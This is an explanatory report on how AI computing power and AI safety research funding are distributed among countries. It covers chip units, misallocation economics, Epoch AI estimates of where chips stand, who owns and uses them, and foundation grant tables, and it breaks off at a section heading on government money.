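# How computing power and AI safety research money are shared between countries: the barriers and the proposed rules

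## What is being shared out, and how to judge the result

The resources being shared out between countries are the chips that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on and the money for research into making AI safe. Companies make most of the decisions about chips when they choose where to build and whom to sell to. Governments influence the outcome through export licences, building permits, data laws and subsidies, and charitable foundations add grants. Economists have a standard method for judging whether a resource is where it does the most good. It also applies to AI, with the large complication that some uses of the resource do harm.

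### Compute and its units

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that counts chips using company accounts, analysts' reports and satellite pictures.

Manufacturers mount several chips in a server with ordinary processors and fast links, then stack the servers in racks. A data centre is a group of buildings full of racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard Nvidia rack, which holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, and needs liquid cooling.

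Developers use compute for training, in which a model learns from data, and for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. Only a small part of the research half goes to the final training runs that produce released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it went to those runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A country with enough chips for one big training run therefore has far fewer than it needs to develop a leading model from scratch, though it can avoid much of the extra computing by copying what others have already learned.

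Chips can serve people who are very far away. By Epoch AI's arithmetic, a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer. This makes remote access practical, so customers can rent chips that stay in someone else's data centre, often in another country. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A chip can therefore be in one country, belong to a company from a second and be used by someone from a third, so anyone counting "a country's compute" has to specify whether they mean location, ownership or use.

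Computing power is usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers) by the H100's rate, 1,979 trillion a second. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion a second and so counts as 0.66 H100e. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.8 H100e under the ratings assumed in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Companies often state their capacity in electrical power instead. For the Nvidia chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, Epoch AI uses a figure of about 945 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment, so a gigawatt was then equivalent to a little under a million H100e. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had delivered roughly 15 million H100e worldwide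 by late 2025. That total has more than tripled each year since 2022, so any count is out of date within months.

American export law measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its rated number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. This definition comes from *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip has several ratings, the highest score counts. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 16,000, so dividing a TPP figure by 16,000 gives the approximate number of H100e. According to the National Law Review's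 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold in a US rule of November 2026 on remote access is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s.

Both units leave out memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model runs. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposed an index that includes them. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, calculated that between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) grew 4.6-fold on this index but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounts for most of the difference. It makes up half of all rated speed but about 73 percent of agent-running capacity, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).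 An H100e count therefore overstates the position of any country whose chips are old. The index is also a calculation, and in a check with the model Kimi K3 a Blackwell chip reached only about half the predicted throughput.

Chips are the subject of so much policy because governments can withhold them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and that one person's copy takes nothing from another's. Chips, however, are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so officials can count them and sellers can refuse to sell them.

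### Safety research, and why it needs chips

Safety research is work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. It includes studying how models work internally, developing training methods meant to stop models from deceiving users, and testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a network or build a weapon. Some work is hard to classify. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so totals for safety spending depend on which work is counted. Companies, foundations and governments pay for this research. Some governments do so through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models or funds research on their risks, whatever its official name.

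Much AI safety research consists of experiments on models, so money for it and access to computing power have to be considered together. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method removes a dangerous behavior has to train a model, probably several times with variations, and then run it on thousands of test cases. The model also has to be strong enough, because a small one may lack the ability under study, and results from it may not hold for the models that people worry about. Researchers can have different levels of access to strong models. Someone with ordinary access can send questions and read the replies, while someone who holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) can also examine the model's internal workings and retrain it.

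Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100e-hour to rent chips in 2024. At that price, 100 H100s for a year cost $1.7 million, and a university group without Anthropic's bulk discounts would pay more. OpenAI had access to about 17,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025. A grant buys less research in a country where chips are scarce or expensive to rent, and it can't buy access to a model if the owner refuses. Theory and policy work need hardly any chips, so the money goes into salaries. Published findings help every country whether or not it paid for them, which makes safety research a global public good and complicates the question of who should fund it.

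### Misallocation

The marginal product of a resource is the extra output from one more unit of it in a given place. If one more chip would yield more in one country than in another, moving a chip to the first country raises total output. Each move also narrows the gap, because extra chips usually yield less the more a country already has. Total output is highest when the marginal product is the same everywhere. A barrier that stops the moves early leaves a gap between the marginal products, which economists call a wedge.

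Hsieh and Klenow (2009) measured misallocation in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*. They give the example of two identical firms, one of which has political connections and borrows cheaply from a state bank while the other pays high rates to informal lenders. Each firm invests until the return on its last unit of capital just covers its own interest rate. The connected firm therefore ends up with capital that yields little, and shifting some of it to the other firm would raise output. Their model represents every obstacle a plant faces as an imaginary tax on its output or its capital. Hsieh and Klenow inferred these taxes from data on some 40,000 Indian plants a year and between 100,000 and 200,000 Chinese firms. They estimated that if labour and capital had been allocated within each industry as well as in the United States, manufacturing productivity would have been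 30 to 50 percent higher in China and 40 to 60 percent higher in India.

Hsieh and Klenow used the United States as the benchmark rather than perfect equality, because data errors and adjustment costs make marginal products look unequal even in a fairly undistorted economy. Later work reviewed by Klenow (2022) supports this caution: much of the variation in output per unit of capital in American manufacturing lies inside single firms, where it is hard to blame a barrier. Hsieh and Klenow compared plants within a country, so applying their reasoning to chips in different countries is an extension of it.

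Two countries are enough to show how the extension works. Let output in each be its productivity times the square root of its compute. Productivity is 2 in the first country, which might have more engineers or more customers, and 1 in the second. There are 100 units of compute to divide:

Y = 2√K₁ + √K₂, with K₁ + K₂ = 100

The marginal products are 1/√K₁ and 1/(2√K₂). They are equal when K₁ is four times K₂, so the best split is 80/20 and total output is 22.4. Now suppose that a barrier forces a 50/50 split. Output falls to 21.2, a loss of about 5 percent. The last unit yields 0.141 in the first country and 0.071 in the second. A 50 percent tax on what users in the first country earn from compute would have the same effect, since they would keep half of 0.141 and have no reason to outbid the second country for another unit. (Stated as a surcharge on the price of chips, the same wedge is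 100 percent, so it pays to check which convention an estimate follows.)

| Split (first/second country) | Total output | Loss | Equivalent tax on use in the first country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80/20 | 22.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 70/30 | 22.2 | 0.7% | 24% |
| 50/50 | 21.2 | 5% | 50% |
| 20/80 | 17.9 | 20% | 75% |
| 0/100 | 10.0 | 55% | 100% |

The loss grows much faster than the tax. Mild barriers reduce output very little in this example, so anyone with limited political capital should focus on the severe ones. The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that output rises with the square root of compute, which determines how quickly extra compute loses its value. If output rose with the 0.8 power of compute instead, the same 50/50 split would lose 14 percent of output.

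The equivalent tax puts different barriers on one scale. A long time to power, which is the time from approval of a data centre project to running chips, keeps compute from a place that could use it. Some states want sovereign compute, meaning capacity under their own law, ownership or operation. The sovereignty premium is the extra cost a buyer attaches to compute under another country's law. A refused export licence counts as a 100 percent tax, reduced to the extent that chips still arrive through diversion, which means moving them to a buyer or country for which they had no licence.

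The tax is hard to estimate because nobody observes a marginal product directly. Price gaps can stand in for it, but only where buyers can get as many chips as they are willing to pay for. You et al. collected prices for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold mainly in China. One report of server prices implied about $35,000 per chip, nearly the same as for H100 servers in 2023, which would mean there was hardly any wedge. Another source gave street prices as high as $69,000, which would make the wedge as large as in the 50/50 example, but You et al. consider the high end unrepresentative.

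### Barriers that correct a harm

All of this values output by what it is worth to its users. The main objection is that the most profitable use of a chip may harm people who had no part in the sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) justified American chip controls on the grounds that advanced models can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and autonomous weapons, and can speed up military decisions. Accidents raise the same problem, because a developer that loses control of a model bears only part of the damage. Concentrating compute among a few holders may also give them power over everyone else that market prices don't reflect.

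In the same example, suppose that harm elsewhere cancels half the value of what the first country makes with its chips. Its net productivity is then 1, the same as the second country's, and 50/50 is the best split. The barrier that lowered output by 5 percent before now raises net output by 5 percent. If harm cancels only a tenth of the value, the best split is about 76/24, and the 50/50 split forced by the barrier gives a lower net output than no barrier would. The barrier breaks even when harm cancels about 31 percent of the value. There is no good way to measure the harm, so two people who agree on every fact about chips can still disagree about a barrier because one puts the harm at 20 percent and the other at 40.

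Even a well-founded barrier restricts too much if it applies to all use when only some use is harmful. Sastry and colleagues, who favour some governance of compute, list several ways it can go wrong. Specialised models can be dangerous while using little compute, so chip limits miss them. Controls give their targets a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. Control over compute can also concentrate power, so a barrier may worsen one of the harms that people cite to justify it.

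### Five tests

An allocation rule is a stated procedure for deciding who gets how much of a limited resource. If harm counts as well as output, judging such a rule requires several tests, and there is no agreed way to weigh their results against each other.

The *output* test uses the calculation above, which gives the percentage by which total output falls short of what the best split would produce. It suits commercial compute better than safety research, because safety findings have no market price.

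*Security* concerns deliberate harm, above all military use by an adversary. Governments can judge it differently, because a licence refusal that one regards as protection may make another feel less safe. A rule that several countries are to accept therefore has to satisfy more than one government on security.

*Accident risk* depends less on a developer's nationality than on how carefully it works and how well safety research keeps pace with computing power. A chip barrier can do well on security but badly on accident risk, for instance if it cuts off the restricted country's safety researchers as well as its army.

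*Fairness* concerns who gains and who loses. The 50/50 barrier in the example reduces the first country's output by 3.7 units and raises the second's by 2.6. Someone who values a unit of output in the second country more than about 1.4 times as much as a unit in the first will prefer the equal split, despite the smaller total. People also define fairness differently, and dividing chips equally per person, by need or by contribution would send them to different places.

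*Enforceability* is whether anyone can detect and stop a breach. Rules on chips are easier to enforce than rules on software, for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give, but remote access weakens this advantage. Suppose the 50/50 barrier applies only to where chips are located, and users in the first country rent 30 of the second country's units over the network. Use is then back at 80/20, but an inspector counting chips would still find 50 in each country.

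## Where the computing power is

Three Epoch AI datasets put China's share of the world's AI compute at 15 percent, about 10 percent, and just over 5 percent. The figures differ because one dataset tracks chips through customs, another lists known GPU clusters, and another divides chip sales among the companies that bought them. None of them covers who is using the chips, which for China could matter more than all the differences between the datasets.

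### Where the chips stand

No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI works out where they are from customs records and domestic production figures. Most countries make no AI chips and have to import them, often already built into servers, and each declared import leaves a customs record. The production figures matter a great deal for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, and about 18 percent in all other countries.

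The American share has been rising. According to figures from the same data in Banyan Hill's investor newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that sales have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest twelve months account for roughly 60 percent of everything ever delivered. China received 18 percent of the chips by number but less than 10 percent of the compute, so the average chip that went there was about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

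Customs forms give the type and value of servers but don't list the chips inside, so converting trade figures into H100e requires assumptions about prices and models. Adding up countries' imports can also count a server twice, because some servers cross more than one border. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146 percent in the year to June 2026, led by servers, while Mexico's server exports were also rising. A server that goes from Taiwan to Mexico and then to Texas appears in both Mexican and US import figures.

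Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. An analyst using the Chinese figures would place those servers in China, while one using the Malaysian figures would leave most of them in Malaysia. If neither country records a shipment, its chips are still counted in the last country that declared them.

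The older cluster database lists more than 500 individual GPU clusters and supercomputers, each with its location, owner, chip type and links to press reports or company statements. As of May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of their total performance and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the database, links this partly to the shrinking share owned by governments and universities.

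The database includes only clusters that someone has written about. Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that its Chinese entries cover only verified systems and so give a lower bound on China's computing power. China's share of the total could still be lower than the database shows, because the list of American clusters is incomplete too. The import estimate is a better guide to national shares because it is more recent and includes chips in small or unannounced server rooms. The cluster database is still useful for finding out what kinds of machines a country has and who runs them.

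### How to size one site

A third way to locate compute is to look at the buildings, as Epoch AI now does with satellite pictures, permits and company filings. In September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. By late November it had 99 sites. That month Epoch AI compared Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, and had to use a different method for each.

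Huawei does not publish how many chips it has at Horinger, so Epoch AI based its estimate on the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can remove. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish summary of the report, puts the total capacity of the four densely cooled buildings at 286 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the share of racks reported to be occupied in the Horinger area, about 76 percent. That would give about 217 megawatts, close to the 216 that Epoch AI projects for the four buildings. As a check, the substation can supply 304 megawatts and the backup generators 230.

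Three of the four buildings were running in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the evidence for each one. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite pictures, working cooling towers sometimes give off visible vapour, and a building with cars parked in front is probably in use. The three buildings had 170 megawatts of IT power (electricity for the computing equipment, excluding cooling). Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for the delay between sale and installation. Its estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total.

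Colossus 2 was easier to estimate because SpaceX gave the chip numbers in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* adds up the batches in the filing to 440,000 Nvidia chips, each equal to about 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI considers a known chip count more reliable than an estimate from cooling equipment, but it also checked the cooling and the gas turbines. These were enough for about 850 and 900 megawatts of IT power respectively, slightly less than the 946 megawatts it calculated from the chips.

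| | Horinger, August 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Compute per megawatt | about 480 H100e | about 1,180 H100e |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100e | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

Horinger therefore has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2 but 18 percent of its power. Comparing the two campuses by megawatts, as press reports often do, makes Horinger look two and a half times as large as it is. If every rack were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e, or nearly 10 percent of the compute of Colossus 2.

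The 7 percent figure is also a poor measure of China against the United States, because Horinger may be Huawei's largest site but isn't China's largest. In a June 2026 table, Epoch AI put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100e. The percentage also goes out of date quickly. By late November Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e, while the next building at Horinger was not due to open until late December.

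### Who owns them

The cluster database's figures of 75 and 15 percent describe where machines are located, but MUFG's bank newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) charts the same figures under the statement that the United States "controls" about 75 percent of frontier compute. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) shows that location and ownership can differ widely in the wider AI supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies have nine recorded positions in the chain, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies have one, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither location nor ownership proves that a government controls anything.

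Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips by starting from the revenue and delivery figures of Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and other suppliers. It then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide the chips among buyers. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, it simulates a range of possible values for the number of chips and each buyer's share, and reports the median. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A later calculation puts their share at 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. Its own TPU chips made up almost 4 million of these (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

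These shares imply a world total of about 20 million H100e, more than the 15 million in Epoch AI's earlier count for late 2025. So it is safer to compare shares within one dataset than to combine absolute numbers from two.

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American companies, and their share has fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025 would raise the Chinese share to between 8 and 9 percent. This would explain most of the gap between the owner data and the import estimate if Chinese customs recorded many of the smuggled chips on arrival, as the Malaysian case suggests.

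Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes other limits of the dataset. Suppliers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so the dataset can include a chip weeks or months before it runs. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, but Epoch AI still assigns their chips to the technology company. The dataset also doesn't record where the chips are, and American companies often build data centres abroad.

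US-headquartered cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022, or 80 percent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that uses Epoch AI's data. The United States has 72 percent of the world's compute within its borders. If both figures are right, American companies' holdings abroad exceed foreign companies' holdings in the United States by roughly 8 percent of the world's compute.

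### Who uses them

Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, so Colossus 2 counts as SpaceXAI's although Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, also use it. Between them, the five big owners rent chips to customers and use them to run their own AI laboratories and power products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses takes the most computing power. Meta, one of the five, has no cloud business and rents some capacity itself.

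The companies that use a data center's chips may be based on another continent. Epoch AI's June 2026 table lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi whose chips belong to the Emirati company G42. It lists Anthropic and G42 as the users of the Lake Mariner site in New York State. A count of chips in the United States would therefore mismeasure what American developers can use, because it would include all of Lake Mariner and none of Stargate UAE.

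The uncertainty is greatest for China, whose companies can rent abroad the computing power they have trouble buying. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that, of the 16 million H100e at American cloud providers, Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million, after subtracting what American laboratories rent. Its author knows of no provider that shares the real figure with the public or the US government. Added to the chips Chinese companies own and the median estimate for smuggling, the lower bound gives China about 12 percent of the world's compute and the upper bound more than half. The upper bound is only what the known figures can't rule out, so the middle of the range is not a best guess.

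Two writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to estimate how much computing power China has. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, Chinese production and a guess at Western cloud rental, and got the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. A colleague who didn't know Zakaria's number then estimated it from demand in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* and got 2.8 million.

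That looks like strong confirmation, but the arithmetic is less reassuring. The demand estimate begins with 237,000 H100e running continuously for chatbots, business software, recommendations, surveillance and similar uses. Chips in service are busy only part of the time, so the author divides by 55 percent and gets 431,000. Another 128,000 for training brings the total to about 558,000. Then comes the step that decides the result. The author assumes that only 20 percent of China's whole stock is working at any moment and divides again:

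558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The author's range for that last figure is 10 to 30 percent, which gives a result between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. A range this wide would agree with almost any plausible supply count, and the author acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. For now, 2 to 3 million H100e is a reasonable working figure for what Chinese companies can use, though rented computing power means the true number could be further above that range than below it.

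### Outside the United States and China

For most countries, the practical question is whether a company or university can rent an AI chip at home. In 2024, Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins took a census of public cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one area through which a provider such as Amazon or Alibaba sells computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that they found regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had at least one with GPUs. The United States and China together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

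The census sorted countries into three groups. "Compute North" has chips suited to training models, "Compute South" has chips suited only to running them, and "Compute Desert" has no GPUs in its public cloud.

By this measure the United States and China have just under half of the world's capacity, while the import data put their share at 82 percent. The census gives a region with a few hundred GPUs the same weight as one with a hundred thousand. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating cloud regions, private clusters and public supercomputers as equivalent, since each gives a different kind of access. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a publicly available supercomputer with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, is about half a percent the size of Colossus 2. It may still be more useful to a Japanese researcher than a much larger private cluster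 closed to outsiders.

The European Union has less than 5 percent of AI compute in MUFG's chart, but Europe's announced projects are far larger than what it has running. At Sines in Portugal, where Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, Epoch AI counted 32,000 H100e in April 2026 and projected 470,000 for late 2027. Plans from 2025 for a one-gigawatt campus in France included close to 500,000 chips, which could be single GPUs or packages of two, according to Epoch AI's cluster database. Sesterce, which plans two sites in eastern France, announced 500,000 GPUs on 600 megawatts. Epoch AI judged the two numbers inconsistent and entered 300,000 GPUs, based on the power figure.

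Large sites are already operating in South-East Asia. In early 2026, the Nusajaya campus in the Malaysian state of Johor had about 280,000 H100e, more than three times what Horinger has now, and Oracle had 84,000 on the Indonesian island of Batam. Epoch AI's table lists no user for Oracle's site.

The Gulf has the largest plans. The cluster database lists the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100e by 2030, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls this a very rough estimate, based on the stated power and completion date, and it assumes much more efficient chips. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, five gigawatts would support fewer than 6 million H100e. The part under construction for OpenAI was due to reach about 250,000 H100e at the start of December 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain has announced up to 500 megawatts, beginning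 with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, equivalent to about 45,000 H100e.

India's largest entry is a one-gigawatt data centre that Reliance Industries plans at Jamnagar for 2027. Epoch AI estimates its computing power at 1.1 million H100e, again calculated from its electrical power, and is unsure which chips the data centre will use.

Africa hardly appears in these sources. Epoch AI's June 2026 table of the largest sites lists none in Africa, though it includes sites where construction has barely begun. Liu and Turobov profile 47 countries and territories, of which three are African: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa. Africa may have smaller projects, but none was large enough, or well enough documented, for Epoch AI to include.

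### Which count suits which question

| Count | United States | China | Question it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customs and production data since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | In which country do the chips stand? | Transit trade and undeclared shipments |
| Known clusters, May 2025 (Epoch AI) | about 75% | 15% | What kinds of machines does a country have? | Only publicly reported clusters |
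| Chip owners, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 71% with five companies | just over 5% | Which companies decide who gets capacity? | No location, no smuggled chips |
| Supply count including rental (ChinaTalk) | not covered | about 2.7 million H100e | What can Chinese developers use? | Rental and smuggling are guesses |
| GPU cloud regions, 2024 (reported by Gomes) | 49 of 101, with China | 49 of 101, with the US | Where can a customer rent a GPU locally? | Ignores the size of a region |
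| Satellite and filing estimates, 2026 (Epoch AI) | Colossus 2: 1,475,000 H100e | Horinger: 81,000 H100e | How big is a site, and is it running? | Covers less than half of world compute |

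## Where the safety research money comes from and goes

In July 2026 the American foundation Coefficient Giving announced a grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new American organisation that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Some of the grant will pay for work in Britain and Australia, because Resolution has researchers in London and Melbourne as well as its main office in Berkeley.

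Each country's share of safety research money, like its share of chips, depends on the counting method. An analyst can assign each sum to the funder's country, the recipient's country or the country where the researchers work. The funder's country is the easiest to establish and shows who makes the decisions. The country where the researchers work matters most for judging whether the money goes where it does the most good, but funders and recipients rarely publish it.

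### The foundations

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, which runs a website for charitable grants, lists itself as a small funder. It calls many of its numbers best guesses, and the 2026 column mixes published totals with targets and hoped-for amounts.

| Funder | Country | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
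| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | United States | $409m | $1,000m | The funder's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | United States | $0 | $250m | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | United Kingdom | $60m | $200m | Target on a job page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | Switzerland | $30m | $100m | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | United Kingdom, Sweden | no figure | $100m | Fundraising plan in a job advertisement |
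| Survival and Flourishing Fund | United States | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | United States | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | United States (assumed) | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | United States | $10m | $20m | Estimate |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Germany | no figure | about $10m | Estimate from a multi-year pledge |
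| BlueDot Impact, Manifund, Transformative AI Fund | United States (assumed for the last) | $7m | $23m | Partly extrapolated |
| Sum | | $566m | $1,852m | |

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund calculated a 2025 total of $409 million by adding up the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI ($324 million) and one for catastrophic risks more widely ($85 million). Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and training new people, up from $168 million in 2024. The two 2025 totals cover different sets of grants, and either is reasonable to use. The foundation says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in the same areas in 2026.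 It committed $352 million in August alone, more than in the whole of 2025.

Researchers will spend much less in 2026 than foundations promise them, because a commitment is a promise that a foundation may pay out over several years. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for Epoch AI covers three years, and its $70 million or more for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models, covers two. Together they come to about $58 million a year. Some money is also conditional. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of the $160 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the work needs.

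Four of the other estimates for 2026 need a discount:

- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* mentions more than $130 million in grants that it was working to finalise in June. By November it had still not published a list of them, and the programme also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people.
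- Longview advises rich donors. It had hoped to move $200 million in 2026, but its later material promises only that the year will be "substantially bigger" than 2025.
- Macroscopic also pays for animal welfare and work on democracy out of its $100 million.
- Astralis plans to "mobilize" about $100 million in 2026 and had reached $60 million by August. Its target of $100 million in actual grants is for 2027.

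If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million, Astralis gives only the $60 million, and Longview and Macroscopic give no more than they did in 2025, the 2026 total drops from $1.85 billion to about $1.5 billion. That is still 2.6 times the 2025 figure, though the size of the increase is uncertain by several hundred million dollars.

The discount also changes the national shares. Funders in the United States provided 84 percent of the 2025 money. Their share for 2026 is 78 percent if every European target is met and 89 percent on the lower figures. Europe's apparent catch-up consists mostly of plans. The German technology investor Jan Beckers made the firmest European commitment, which is also one of the smallest. In September 2026 he pledged €50 million to the Berlin-based GTR fund, to be paid over three to seven years, or between €7 million and €17 million a year.

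A foundation and its donors aren't always from the same country. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is American, but $34 million of the $63 million recommended in its main 2026 round comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz provides the other $29 million, on top of what he gives through Coefficient Giving. More than half of all the philanthropic money expected in 2026 therefore comes mainly from one American couple, Moskovitz and his wife. If they changed their minds, it would affect the field more than the closure of every European fund.

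### Who receives it, and where they work

It isn't possible yet to sort all the grants by recipient. By October, Coefficient Giving's public lists included only about $287 million of its 2026 grants, and neither the Resolution grant nor the Redwood grant was among them. The six awards below are a sample that can give a rough idea of where the money goes. Each is worth at least $10 million, and the funder, the recipient or Manifund has disclosed the amount. Each award counts in full toward the country where the recipient has its main office, regardless of the grant's length.

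| Recipient | Amount | Period | Main office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution | $160m, of which $52m conditional | not stated | United States |
| Redwood Research | over $70m | 2 years | United States |
| Epoch AI | $68m | 3 years | United States |
| FAR.AI | over $30m, several funders | committed in 2025 | United States |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6m | 3 years | United Kingdom when awarded, now United States |
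| Institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10m | initial grant | not assigned |

American organisations received 90 percent of this money, or 97 percent if BlueDot counts as American. The difference is the $25.6 million that went to BlueDot, which trains people for careers in AI safety and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026.

The sample somewhat exaggerates American dominance because it consists of six large awards, all involving Coefficient Giving. Smaller grants reach more countries. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, the grant list Coefficient Giving published under its old name, Open Philanthropy, includes $461,069 for Training for Good, partly for a fellowship in European technology policy. Astralis supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute in Geneva, and GTR has supported Apollo Research in London and the KIRA Center in Berlin. The Astralis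 and GTR grants can't be included in the percentages without their amounts. Even if they totaled $50 million, the American share of the enlarged sample would still be about 80 percent.

It is harder to tell where the work is done. Resolution doesn't publish how much of its budget goes to staff outside the United States, and every tenth that does moves $16 million to another country's total. Its founder Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute, and other founders worked on the institute's alignment team. Britain did not transfer any money to Resolution, but some research capacity that British taxpayers had paid for is now in a Californian organisation. The institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* says the American branch was opened partly to hire more people, so some of Britain's safety budget also pays for staff in California.

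### Government money

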